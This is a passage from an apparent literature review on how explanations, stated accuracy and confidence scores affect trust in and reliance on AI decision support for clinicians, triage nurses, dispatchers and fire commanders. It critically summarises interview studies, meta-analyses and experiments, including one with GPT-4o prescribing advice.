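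Most of them expected to learn to trust such software by using it. Eleven mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or the chance to compare its predictions with what happened to their patients. Nine wanted evidence that it worked, and one doctor would trust it sooner if it had always outperformed the clinicians in a similar hospital. Six cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, because finding out what was wrong with the patient was the staff's job anyway.

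That attitude makes sense at a bedside, where someone can examine the patient to check the software's conclusion without knowing its reasons. Twelve of the 14 saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient. Dispatchers can check an alert only against the caller's answers, so they might need the reasons more.

The clinicians did want explanations. Ten asked for information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. One nurse saw little value in being told a patient's length of stay, since staff already know that longer stays bring more complications. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. Six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased, which is transparency but not explanation. Trust also depended on the task. One senior doctor would let the software list the patients to see first but not choose a drug or a dose.

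Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and staff are inexperienced, and matter less once people have learned how well the tool performs. This is plausible, but the interviews offer little support for it. Only two of the 14 interviewees said that the need for explanations depends on experience, and none of them had used an AI alert long enough to lose interest in its explanations. A proper test would follow the same staff through months of use.

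### When two explanations of one alert disagree

Two explanation algorithms can give different reasons for the same output, because each approximates the model in its own way. Rahman and colleagues studied whether this would bother clinicians. They showed the 14 participants a prototype built on real hospital records. Its model predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Next to each alert, the prototype showed two lists of the three factors that contributed most, one from each explanation method.

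Both alerts were correct. For one patient, the first method listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the top factor, but the second method left it out. For the other patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision, and a senior doctor said that doctors often reach one conclusion from several kinds of evidence. They planned to rely on their own assessment of the patient. They cared much more about whether the alerts were right, because too many false alarms would wear staff down and destroy their trust.

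They still cared what the explanations said. Twelve said they would trust the software more when it agreed with their own understanding of the patient. A neonatal doctor preferred one of the two methods because "it fits with my ground truth". Three thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one of them said a piece of information out of context could make a doctor less certain.

The tolerance of conflicting explanations depended on the alerts being correct, which nobody can know when an alert first appears. A doctor who sees two conflicting lists beside a wrong alert might become suspicious of it, or she might pick the list that matches her first impression and become more confident in a mistake. Rahman and colleagues included no wrong alerts, so their interviews cannot show which reaction is more likely.

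The preference for familiar reasons raises the same concern. Suppose software wrongly warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient whose temperature is rising because of a drug. A doctor would expect to see "rising temperature" as a reason for the alert, so the explanation would make the false alert more convincing. An explanation that matches the patient's condition may also be unfaithful to the model, because the vital sign it cites can be accurate even if the model responded to something else.

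### Triage nurses who already use AI

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, invited all 196 eligible triage nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments to complete a questionnaire in the summer of 2025, and 162 gave usable answers. All had used the same AI software for at least three months. It reads a patient's vital signs and main complaint and recommends one of four levels of urgency, but the nurse makes the decision.

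The nurses rated statements about whether the software gave understandable reasons, which Jiang and colleagues call perceived explainability. They also rated their attitude to using it, which is close to trust but not the same. If two nurses gave the same answers about everything else in the model, but one rated explainability one standard deviation higher, her attitude would be an estimated 0.385 standard deviations more favourable on average (95% interval 0.280 to 0.484). A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.

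Psychological safety (0.401) and the software's fit with the work of triage (0.483) had slightly larger coefficients. Psychological safety here means the nurse's belief that she could use, question or override the software without being blamed. The intervals for all three factors overlap, so their order is uncertain. Nurses with a more favourable attitude also had a stronger intention to keep using the software (0.629). Multiplying this coefficient by explainability's 0.385 gives about 0.24 for the indirect link between explainability and intention.

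These figures do not estimate what would happen if the software gave better reasons. Every nurse used the same system, so differences in their ratings must come mainly from the nurses themselves or from how their hospitals introduced it. Hospital differences accounted for only about 2% of the variation in perceived explainability. A nurse who likes the software may rate everything about it more generously, including its reasons. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, and that collecting all the answers from the same people at one time may have biased the results.

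The finding on psychological safety is relevant to a complaint in the accountability debate, that an employer may blame a dispatcher for dismissing an alert even though she could not examine the reasons for it. An explanation gives her something to cite when she defends her decision, but it will not protect her if her employer punishes anyone who overrides the software. One of the Australian doctors described the same problem within clinical teams, expecting the software's output to become a "bargaining chip" in disagreements because people trust data in black and white more than a colleague's intuition. Interviews and surveys are good evidence on this kind of need. If nurses say they could not justify an override without knowing the software's reasons, their employer has grounds to provide those reasons even if they don't improve anyone's judgement.

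### Why fire commanders may need a different kind of reason

Triage nurses and intensive-care staff usually have a patient in front of them and a limited set of choices, while fire commanders have to make sense of a whole scene as it changes. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) argues that most decision-support software is badly suited to the commanders' work. It comes from EMERDEC, an Austrian project that studies the first phase of emergency operations through workshops, interviews, observation and simulation. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and accident reports, and does not measure firefighters' trust in AI.

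Command manuals describe decision-making as collecting information, working out several options and comparing them. Kern and colleagues point to evidence that experienced commanders rarely do this under pressure. According to the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, they recognise a familiar pattern, imagine how the first plausible action would play out and take it if it seems likely to work. Software designed around the manuals' method gives commanders more data to weigh, so it may add to their mental load without improving their decisions. Kern and colleagues think this mismatch helps explain why front-line commanders have made little use of such software.

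Recognition can also fail. In 2013, firefighters in West, Texas, fought a fire at a fertiliser depot in the usual way because it looked like an ordinary building fire. Ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them.

If software had advised that crew to withdraw, they would probably have wanted a reason, because the advice would have contradicted what they saw and their training. A list of weighted factors would have been slow to read. A short warning that the ammonium nitrate inside could explode within minutes might have been enough, even without any explanation of how the software worked, because it would have changed how they understood the fire. Firefighters may therefore need reasons for a recommendation more than they need to understand the model, although only tests with firefighters could establish that.

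### What the public chooses when explanations cost accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Participants liked interpretable AI in a wide range of uses, regardless of how accurate the system was or how much it decided by itself. They rated interpretability as more important when stakes were high and resources were scarce, as they are in emergencies, but they gave accuracy priority over interpretability.

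People can value explanations highly and still value accuracy more, so surveys can easily exaggerate the demand for explanations. When people are asked whether explanations are important, with no mention of a trade-off, someone who would not give up a single correct diagnosis to get them may still say yes.

Two citizens' juries in the UK reached a similar view after each deliberated for five days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) describes how the juries, each with 18 members, chose between three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in two healthcare scenarios and two others. They favoured accuracy in the healthcare scenarios but gave explainability equal or greater weight in the others.

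Their reasons help explain the difference. Those who favoured accuracy cited the effects of decisions on individuals and society, and more efficient services. Those who favoured explainability valued the chance to learn from a decision and do better next time. A rejected job applicant, for example, could use an explanation to prepare a stronger application. A man in cardiac arrest cannot use one, though his family might want it later and the ambulance service might learn from it.

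Medicine also stood out in a 2025 experiment at Saarland University and the University of Freiburg, where participants favoured accuracy over transparency more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people online to choose a system from the point of view of an organisation that would deploy it in one of these settings. Participants' choices did not depend on whether they would have to justify them, which is surprising if people want transparency mainly to defend their decisions. Their choices also did not depend on whether the description gave a system's accuracy or its error rate.

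Hunsicker and colleagues' change of wording affected how trustworthy participants thought the system was and how much they trusted it, even though a system that is right in 95% of cases is the same as one that is wrong in 5%. This is a good reason not to take stated trust as a sign that a system deserves it.

These studies are better evidence of what the public would want an ambulance service to buy than of what a dispatcher needs on her screen. They also made participants choose between accuracy and transparency, a choice a service may not face if Rudin is right that an interpretable model can often be as accurate as a black box. Healthcare is a broad category, and preferences about it may not apply to every emergency decision. Someone who prefers the more accurate scan might still want to know why software has predicted a flood before leaving home.

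### How strongly explanation and trust are related

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, which they selected from 1,305 search results. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true relationship to differ from one study to another. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as 0.194, with a slightly narrower interval.)

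Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so a correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The relationship might be stronger in practice than that percentage makes it sound. If half the people in an experiment saw explanations and half did not, the same correlation would mean that average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher among those who saw them. The average person who saw explanations would then report more trust than about 66% of those who did not.

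The correlation also varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if they follow a bell curve, 95% lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations might therefore have almost nothing to do with trust in one setting and account for about 15% of its variation in another. Neither the average nor the range shows where dispatchers or paramedics would fall.

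Atf and Lewis did not estimate how accuracy or a track record affects trust, so the weak correlation they found for explanations does not show that either one does more for trust. Sixty of their 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis do not explain how they got correlations from those 30 studies to include in the average.

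Reviews of research with clinicians report more favourable results, but from small and often weak studies. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten suitable studies up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five of them, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation. Eight of the ten used surveys. One study had two participants, and another did not clearly report how many it had. The reviewers judged that every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

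Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 medical imaging studies found in a search that ran to November 2025. Thirty-three of the studies measured trust or confidence directly. Explanations raised it in 24, had mixed effects in seven, made no difference in one and lowered it in one. Most of the 51 studies had a high risk of bias, and about two-thirds involved ten clinicians or fewer. In 20 studies, clinicians rated explanations without a formal comparison, so those studies could not show that the clinicians would have trusted the system less without them.

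The count of 24 out of 33 is compatible with the weak correlation that Atf and Lewis found, because it shows how often researchers reported an increase, not how large the increase was. A small effect can produce many positive findings, especially if researchers are less likely to publish studies that find nothing.

### When more trust is the wrong result

Increasing trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system less than it deserved. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much trust in wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate. In the one imaging study where trust fell, radiologists saw explanations that located prostate lesions poorly. Their lower trust may have been justified, or the model may have deserved more trust than they gave it, since an explanation algorithm can point to the wrong place even when the model's diagnosis is correct.

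Users may be satisfied with an explanation they haven't understood. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists judged how well they understood six kinds of AI output. Tests showed that they often understood the output less well than they thought. A user who makes this mistake could sincerely report that an explanation increased their trust while drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

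Clinicians also use explanations in ways their designers did not intend. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Naiseh and colleagues watched doctors and pharmacists use AI advice on cancer prescriptions. Some skipped the explanations because they were long, redundant or irrelevant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study by the same team, 41 practitioners were more willing to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not make them better at spotting incorrect recommendations.

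Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly tested whether explanations made people more or less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found an improvement used explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI's advice.

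## Experiments that show users the system's accuracy, confidence or limits

Clinicians and members of the public say they care more about an AI system's accuracy than about its explanations. Experiments suggest that information about a system's performance also has more effect than explanations on how people use its advice. But most of this information makes people more willing to follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. Information about the particular case sometimes helps them tell right advice from wrong.

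### Outcome feedback against explanations

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared explanations with outcome feedback, which tells users what happened after each decision. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 through Prolific. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event. They saw each person's age and race, the pair's ratings of each other and a score for how similar their interests were. After judging every couple without help, they saw an AI's prediction for each one and could revise their estimates. The AI was more accurate on average than the participants, who earned more money for better estimates.

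Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall (a global explanation) or of the factors behind that prediction (a local explanation). In each group, some people learned after every final estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. Feedback increased it by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% interval) and by 0.10 to 0.44 in the second. Three of the four intervals for the two kinds of explanation included zero.

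Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations brought no robust improvement in trust, but both kinds of explanation did increase reliance when the two experiments were pooled. The midpoints of the intervals are about 0.3 for feedback and between 0.09 and 0.15 for explanations, which suggests that explanations worked a third to a half as well as feedback.

The effects on accuracy were smaller. The table shows how much the AI's advice reduced participants' average error under each condition, and how often revising an answer made it better or worse.

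| Shown with the AI's prediction | Change in average error | Estimates that improved | Estimates that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | 57% (error down 31%) | 21% (error up 62%) |
| Global explanation | −17.0% | 59% (down 34%) | 24% (up 61%) |
| Local explanation | −15.8% | 59% (down 35%) | 24% (up 68%) |
| Feedback | −18.5% | 57% (down 43%) | 23% (up 72%) |
| Feedback and global explanation | −22.1% | 58% (down 47%) | 22% (up 71%) |
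| Feedback and local explanation | −21.4% | 59% (down 45%) | 22% (up 74%) |

Feedback made both improvements and mistakes larger but did not increase the share of estimates that improved, which suggests that people moved further towards the AI whether or not it was right. Since the AI usually had the better estimate, this still reduced the average error, though the reduction was statistically significant only in the first experiment. Explanations had no significant effect on error in either experiment.

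Feedback also made people react to single failures. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had lost accuracy by following the AI relied on it less in their estimate for the next couple, and that estimate tended to be worse. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers worked, describes this as expecting perfection from AI. This reaction could be a serious problem in a dispatch centre. If only 23% of alerts are true, as in the earlier invented example, about three in four would be false. Each false alert would encourage the dispatcher to ignore the next one, even though acting on all of them may be the right policy.

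Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that many outcomes cannot be observed in time to give users feedback. To give a dispatcher feedback, her employer would have to match alerts to hospital records and report the results to her. Even then, her own cases of a rare emergency would give her little evidence of the system's accuracy.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

An employer that cannot provide quick feedback can at least tell staff how accurate the software was in testing. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied whether people respond to such a figure, and whether they still do after seeing how well the model performed. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk made yes-or-no predictions about 40 speed-dating events, saw the model's prediction for each and could then change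 their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and the others were told that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

People who were told the model had a higher accuracy switched to its answer more often and reported more trust in it. The effect shrank once they had seen the model's actual score, but it did not disappear. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no significant difference, though Yin and colleagues warn that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-and-death decisions, might.

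The other two experiments varied the accuracy people observed. The stated accuracy had almost no influence once people had seen the model be right only 55% of the time, but it still mattered when they had seen it be right every time. Whatever the stated accuracy, people who had seen the model do better trusted it more. Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compare the model's score with their own and trust it more when its score is higher.

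All participants in the first experiment saw the same predictions, so better advice does not explain why those shown a higher accuracy figure relied on the model more. The stated figures were true, because Yin and colleagues built four models that had scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other cases but gave identical answers on these 40. An ambulance service could be in a similar position if it buys software because of an excellent validation report and then uses it on calls unlike those in the test.

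People may also respond more to the presence of an accuracy figure than to its size. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that a statement of accuracy increased trust in a system for detecting deceptive writing even when the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. When they explained the 50% as a frequency, the increase almost vanished. However, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, found that written guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. Participants in that study did trust the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones.

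He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance or better results.

Observed accuracy has a more consistent effect on trust, even when explanations are present. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time and whose explanations varied in faithfulness. A less accurate classifier never ranked above a more accurate one for trust, however faithful its explanations were. This supports the view that performance matters more than explanation, but the gap between 97% and 3% is far wider than that between two products a service might consider buying.

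### When transparency lowers reliance

In a 2020 experiment, more transparency made people follow an AI less and get more answers wrong. Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt asked 200 people to classify short texts as positive or negative and paid them for each right answer (*Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*). An AI tool suggested a classification. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI most, some saw a confidence score, some saw both and some saw neither.

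Biessmann and colleagues attribute part of the harm to the confidence scores. The AI often gave correct suggestions with low confidence scores, and participants who saw those scores tended to reject the suggestions. A score of 65% still means the AI is probably right, and overruling it makes sense only for someone with a higher chance of being right.

Accuracy fell when participants relied less on the suggestions, so the ones they newly rejected must have been right more often than wrong. Lower reliance could have raised accuracy instead, because Biessmann and colleagues report that participants made up to six times as many mistakes by following wrong suggestions as by ignoring right ones. The result is evidence about behaviour more than attitude, and the task was easy, so people may reasonably have preferred their own reading of a sentence.

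### What a confidence score can add

A confidence score has an advantage over an average accuracy figure because it applies to the case in front of the user. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing a score with each prediction helped people match their trust to the model's chance of being right. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on this. However, the scores alone did not improve the joint decisions of person and model. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, summarise this result and note that it also matters whether the person knows enough to make up for the model's errors.

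An invented example shows why. A user working alone is right 75% of the time. In half of all cases the AI reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. In the other half it reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. If the user always follows the AI, she is right in 77.5% of cases. If she follows it only when it reports 95% confidence and otherwise uses her own judgement, she is right in 85%, the average of 95% and 75%.

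This gain depends on two assumptions. The scores must be honest, and the user must be equally good at both halves. If either assumption fails, the gain can vanish:

| Invented figures | User alone | AI alone | User follows AI only at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 75% | 77.5% | 85% |
| User is right in 90% of the first half and 60% of the second | 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| AI is right in only 75% of the cases where it reports 95% | 75% | 67.5% | 75% |

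In the second row, the user is no better than the AI at the cases she keeps for herself, so she might as well have followed it throughout. In the third, the AI is no better than she is at the cases she hands over. More generally, let *s* be the share of cases with high confidence. Compared with always following the AI, the selective user gains

(1 − *s*) × (her accuracy − the AI's accuracy in low-confidence cases),

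where her accuracy also refers to the low-confidence cases. Compared with working alone, she gains

*s* × (the AI's accuracy − her accuracy in high-confidence cases).

Both differences must be positive for the pair to do better than either partner alone. The first may often not be positive, because the same things can make a case hard for both software and people. A bad phone line, for example, probably makes a call as hard for a dispatcher to assess as for the software. She is more likely to help where she has information the software lacks, such as a second caller's account of the same collapse.

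The example also gives every mistake equal weight, which an ambulance service would not do. Asking the caller one more question takes little time, so low confidence in an alert is a reason to check it, and rarely to dismiss it.

### Whether people act on confidence scores

For the scores to help, users must also let them affect their decisions. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's confidence had a fairly large effect on how accurate people believed the model to be. The effect size, roughly the share of variation explained, was 11%. But it was 0.5% or less for how often people agreed with the model, how often they switched to its answer and how much they said they trusted it, and none of these three effects was statistically significant.

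Stated accuracy had significant effects on all four measures, which supports the claim that overall performance matters more to people than confidence. But the effects on behaviour were tiny. Stated accuracy explained 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 0.8% in switching, compared with 3.5% in stated trust. A service that used a questionnaire to judge the figure's influence would therefore overestimate its effect on decisions.

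### Making the scores honest

Confidence scores are often too high, so Nizri and colleagues tested whether correcting them would change what people do. A score is calibrated if events with a score of 80% happen about 80% of the time. (Calibrated trust is different because it describes the user.) In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers, decided whether to approve applications and earned small bonuses for good decisions. In both experiments, each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

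A standard correction reduced the average gap between the reported probability and the actual frequency from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. Participants' trust did not change significantly, and their decisions followed the corrected scores about as closely as the uncorrected ones. They gave the lowest trust ratings to a version in which the outcomes were random, which made the forecasts worthless.

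Nizri and colleagues also tried a second correction, based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If the screen shows a probability *p*, people act as though it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>.

With γ at 0.71, a value that earlier research estimated for Americans, people treat a stated probability of 90% as about 79% and one of 10% as about 17%. The correction reverses this distortion, so to make people act on a true probability of 80%, the screen has to show more than 90%.

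In both experiments, adding this second correction to calibrated scores did significantly increase the correlation between decisions and predictions, compared with calibration alone. Trust ratings again stayed the same.

This method would be hard to defend in a dispatch centre because it shows a number that the developers know to be false. For a rare emergency, it would also make the risk look lower than it is. If the software correctly estimated a 23% chance of cardiac arrest, the dispatcher would see about 17%. She might then react as the developers intended, but an inquiry that compared her screen with the software's real estimate would find that the service had understated the danger to her. Closer agreement with the predictions also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, though the two should go together when the predictions are good.

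However, Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Overstated confidence can help when people follow good advice too rarely, as the dermatologists in the earlier example did. It would do harm when people already follow the AI too readily or when the AI has become less accurate.

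### One score for an answer, or many

An LLM's answer can contain several claims, some much more certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed a display of this uncertainty should be. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with an LLM's answers, four of which were right. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words that grew darker as uncertainty rose.

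| Uncertainty information | Agreed when the LLM was right | Agreed when the LLM was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Shading words significantly increased overall agreement with the LLM, from 67.4% to 73.0%. The rise was about six points whether the LLM was right or wrong, so participants relied on it more without getting better at spotting its errors. This is an odd effect for a display of uncertainty. Perhaps people found the many unshaded words reassuring.

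Participants checked answers less when they saw scores for each step. They clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% among those who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help.

Participants checked less and were about as accurate, which could be counted as a benefit. They also searched more when the LLM was wrong than when it was right, so they still checked where it was needed. But checking outside sources probably kept their accuracy above 50%, the score they would have got by always following the LLM. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used uncertainty estimates of ordinary quality, which often show high confidence even when the answer is wrong. Someone who checks less because of such estimates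 may eventually miss an error that a quick search would have caught.

A dispatcher cannot search the web during a call, but she can ask the caller another question. The danger is that she might similarly rely on a detailed display of the software's uncertainty instead of asking. Nobody in this experiment was short of time, so we cannot tell from it whether a busy dispatcher would read step-by-step scores at all.

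### Telling users where the system is strong or weak

Services can also report how accurate the software has been on similar cases. An overall error rate may not apply to an unusual call, which was the difficulty in the earlier argument over reliabilism. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained a decision tree on the model's record of right and wrong answers, which sorted people into groups in which the model had done better or worse. For each new person, the system could report the model's accuracy in that person's group, such as 82.5%.

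The 272 participants, recruited through Prolific, were split into five groups of about 50. One group worked without the AI, and a second saw only the AI's answers. The other three saw the answers along with either a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, a confidence score for each answer, or the AI's accuracy for similar people. Everyone made ten practice decisions and 40 paid ones, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

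| Information shown | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The AI was right on 80% of the paid cases. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, and their averages were slightly above the AI's score. This looks like the gain in the invented example, though much smaller. People shown confidence scores got about one more answer right in 40 than they would have by following the AI every time.

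The groups differed because they relied on the advice differently. Compared with showing the answer alone, stating the system's overall accuracy raised the odds of following right advice by about 32% and the odds of following wrong advice by about 33%, although the second increase was not statistically significant. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar people each more than doubled the odds of following right advice, without significantly changing the odds of following wrong advice. By that measure, only information about the particular case improved calibration.

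People followed the scores even when the scores were misleading. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four had low scores and four had high scores. When the score was low, showing people the AI's confidence reduced the odds that they followed the mistake by about 39%, and showing its accuracy for similar people reduced them by about 45%. When the score was high, showing confidence multiplied the odds by 2.8, and showing accuracy for similar people multiplied them by 1.9. Accuracy for similar people did slightly better in both cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

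The benefit of such a display therefore depends on what proportion of the AI's mistakes have high scores. In the invented example, only one mistake in nine did. Behzad and colleagues raised this to half, which was a hard test, and people still gained overall. An emergency service would want to know this proportion before showing scores to dispatchers, because they are least likely to catch a missed cardiac arrest when the AI's wrong answer has a high score. The decision tree that found the model's weak spots was only 66% accurate at predicting mistakes, and it had far more data to learn from than any service has about rare emergencies.

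Warning people about weaknesses seems to have less effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK different introductions to an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One group saw no examples of its predictions. A second saw examples in which it was confident, a third saw examples in which it was not, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

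Participants then looked at 15 cases, each shown with a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with the AI's actual performance.

Most of the results were null. The examples made almost no difference, whether they showed the AI at its best or its worst. The warning about distorted photographs did not affect answers to a general trust questionnaire once the analysis allowed for differences that existed before the experiment. It did affect ratings of individual cases compared with the group that saw no examples, but the difference in how well those ratings matched the AI's performance depended on how the researchers measured performance.

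The set of 15 cases that a participant happened to receive explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. For trust in individual predictions, the set explained about 31% on average, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but this comparison exaggerates how much they noticed. The AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the gap between a person's trust and the AI's accuracy would differ too, even if everyone gave the same ratings. The inference may still be partly true, since the set of cases also explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

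Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, which is less surprising given that participants never learned which predictions were right. They also gave nearly the same answers when rating their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its accuracy, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants made no diagnoses of their own, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning would stop anyone from following bad advice. A service that tells its dispatchers the software has trouble with accents should therefore not assume that they will allow for this during a call, especially if they are not told afterwards which alerts were correct.

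## Experiments that add reasons to a recommendation

Reasons are supposed to help users judge whether a particular recommendation is right, which they can't tell from the AI's overall accuracy. In recent experiments, written reasons have mostly made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. The clearest exception is an experiment in which users could check each reason at a glance.

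### Prescribing with advice from GPT-4o

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, to choose drugs for patients described in short written cases. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of 817 exam questions, each with five options and one right answer. Advice from the LLM GPT-4o was right 73% of the time. The students had scored 62% on ten similar questions without help.

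For each case, a student first divided 100 points among the five drugs to show how likely she thought each was to be right. She then saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. Half the students saw only a recommendation, and the other half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning about the patient's history and test results. Students earned more for putting more points on the right drug, and their accuracy also determined a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

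| Average points on the right drug | Without reasons | With reasons | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 (4.9 to 7.7) |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 (−8.0 to −1.8) |

The effects were much larger when the student's first choice differed from the advice. If her first choice was wrong and GPT-4o was right, reasons raised her final points on the right drug from 74.6 to 88.4. If her first choice was right and GPT-4o was wrong, reasons lowered her final points on the right drug from 35.7 to 21.3. RAIR and RSR describe the same two situations, but they count changed answers, whereas Khanna and colleagues measured shifts in probability. The gain and the loss were both about 14 points, which suggests that reasons made students easier to persuade but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

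Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate students must have thought GPT-4o was, judging by how far they moved. Suppose a student gives a drug a probability *p*, and GPT-4o then recommends it. If she thinks GPT-4o is right with probability *m*, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four drugs, her new probability should be

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)/4).

A student who starts out 30% confident and thinks GPT-4o is right 73% of the time should move to 82%. If she moves to 90%, she is treating GPT-4o as 84% accurate.

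By this measure, students who saw reasons treated GPT-4o as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that the first figure is 15 points too high. But students who saw no reasons treated it as 84% and 76% accurate, so most of the excess was present without reasons. Also, the instructions gave the accuracy only as above 70%, and a student could reasonably have guessed 80%.

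The proposed explanation for these results is that an LLM writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. People tend to hesitate and hedge when they explain something they are unsure of, which warns the listener. An LLM may not, so a student who takes a convincing paragraph as a sign of accuracy will be misled. This is plausible, but Khanna and colleagues assumed equal fluency in their mathematical model. Their results are consistent with that assumption.

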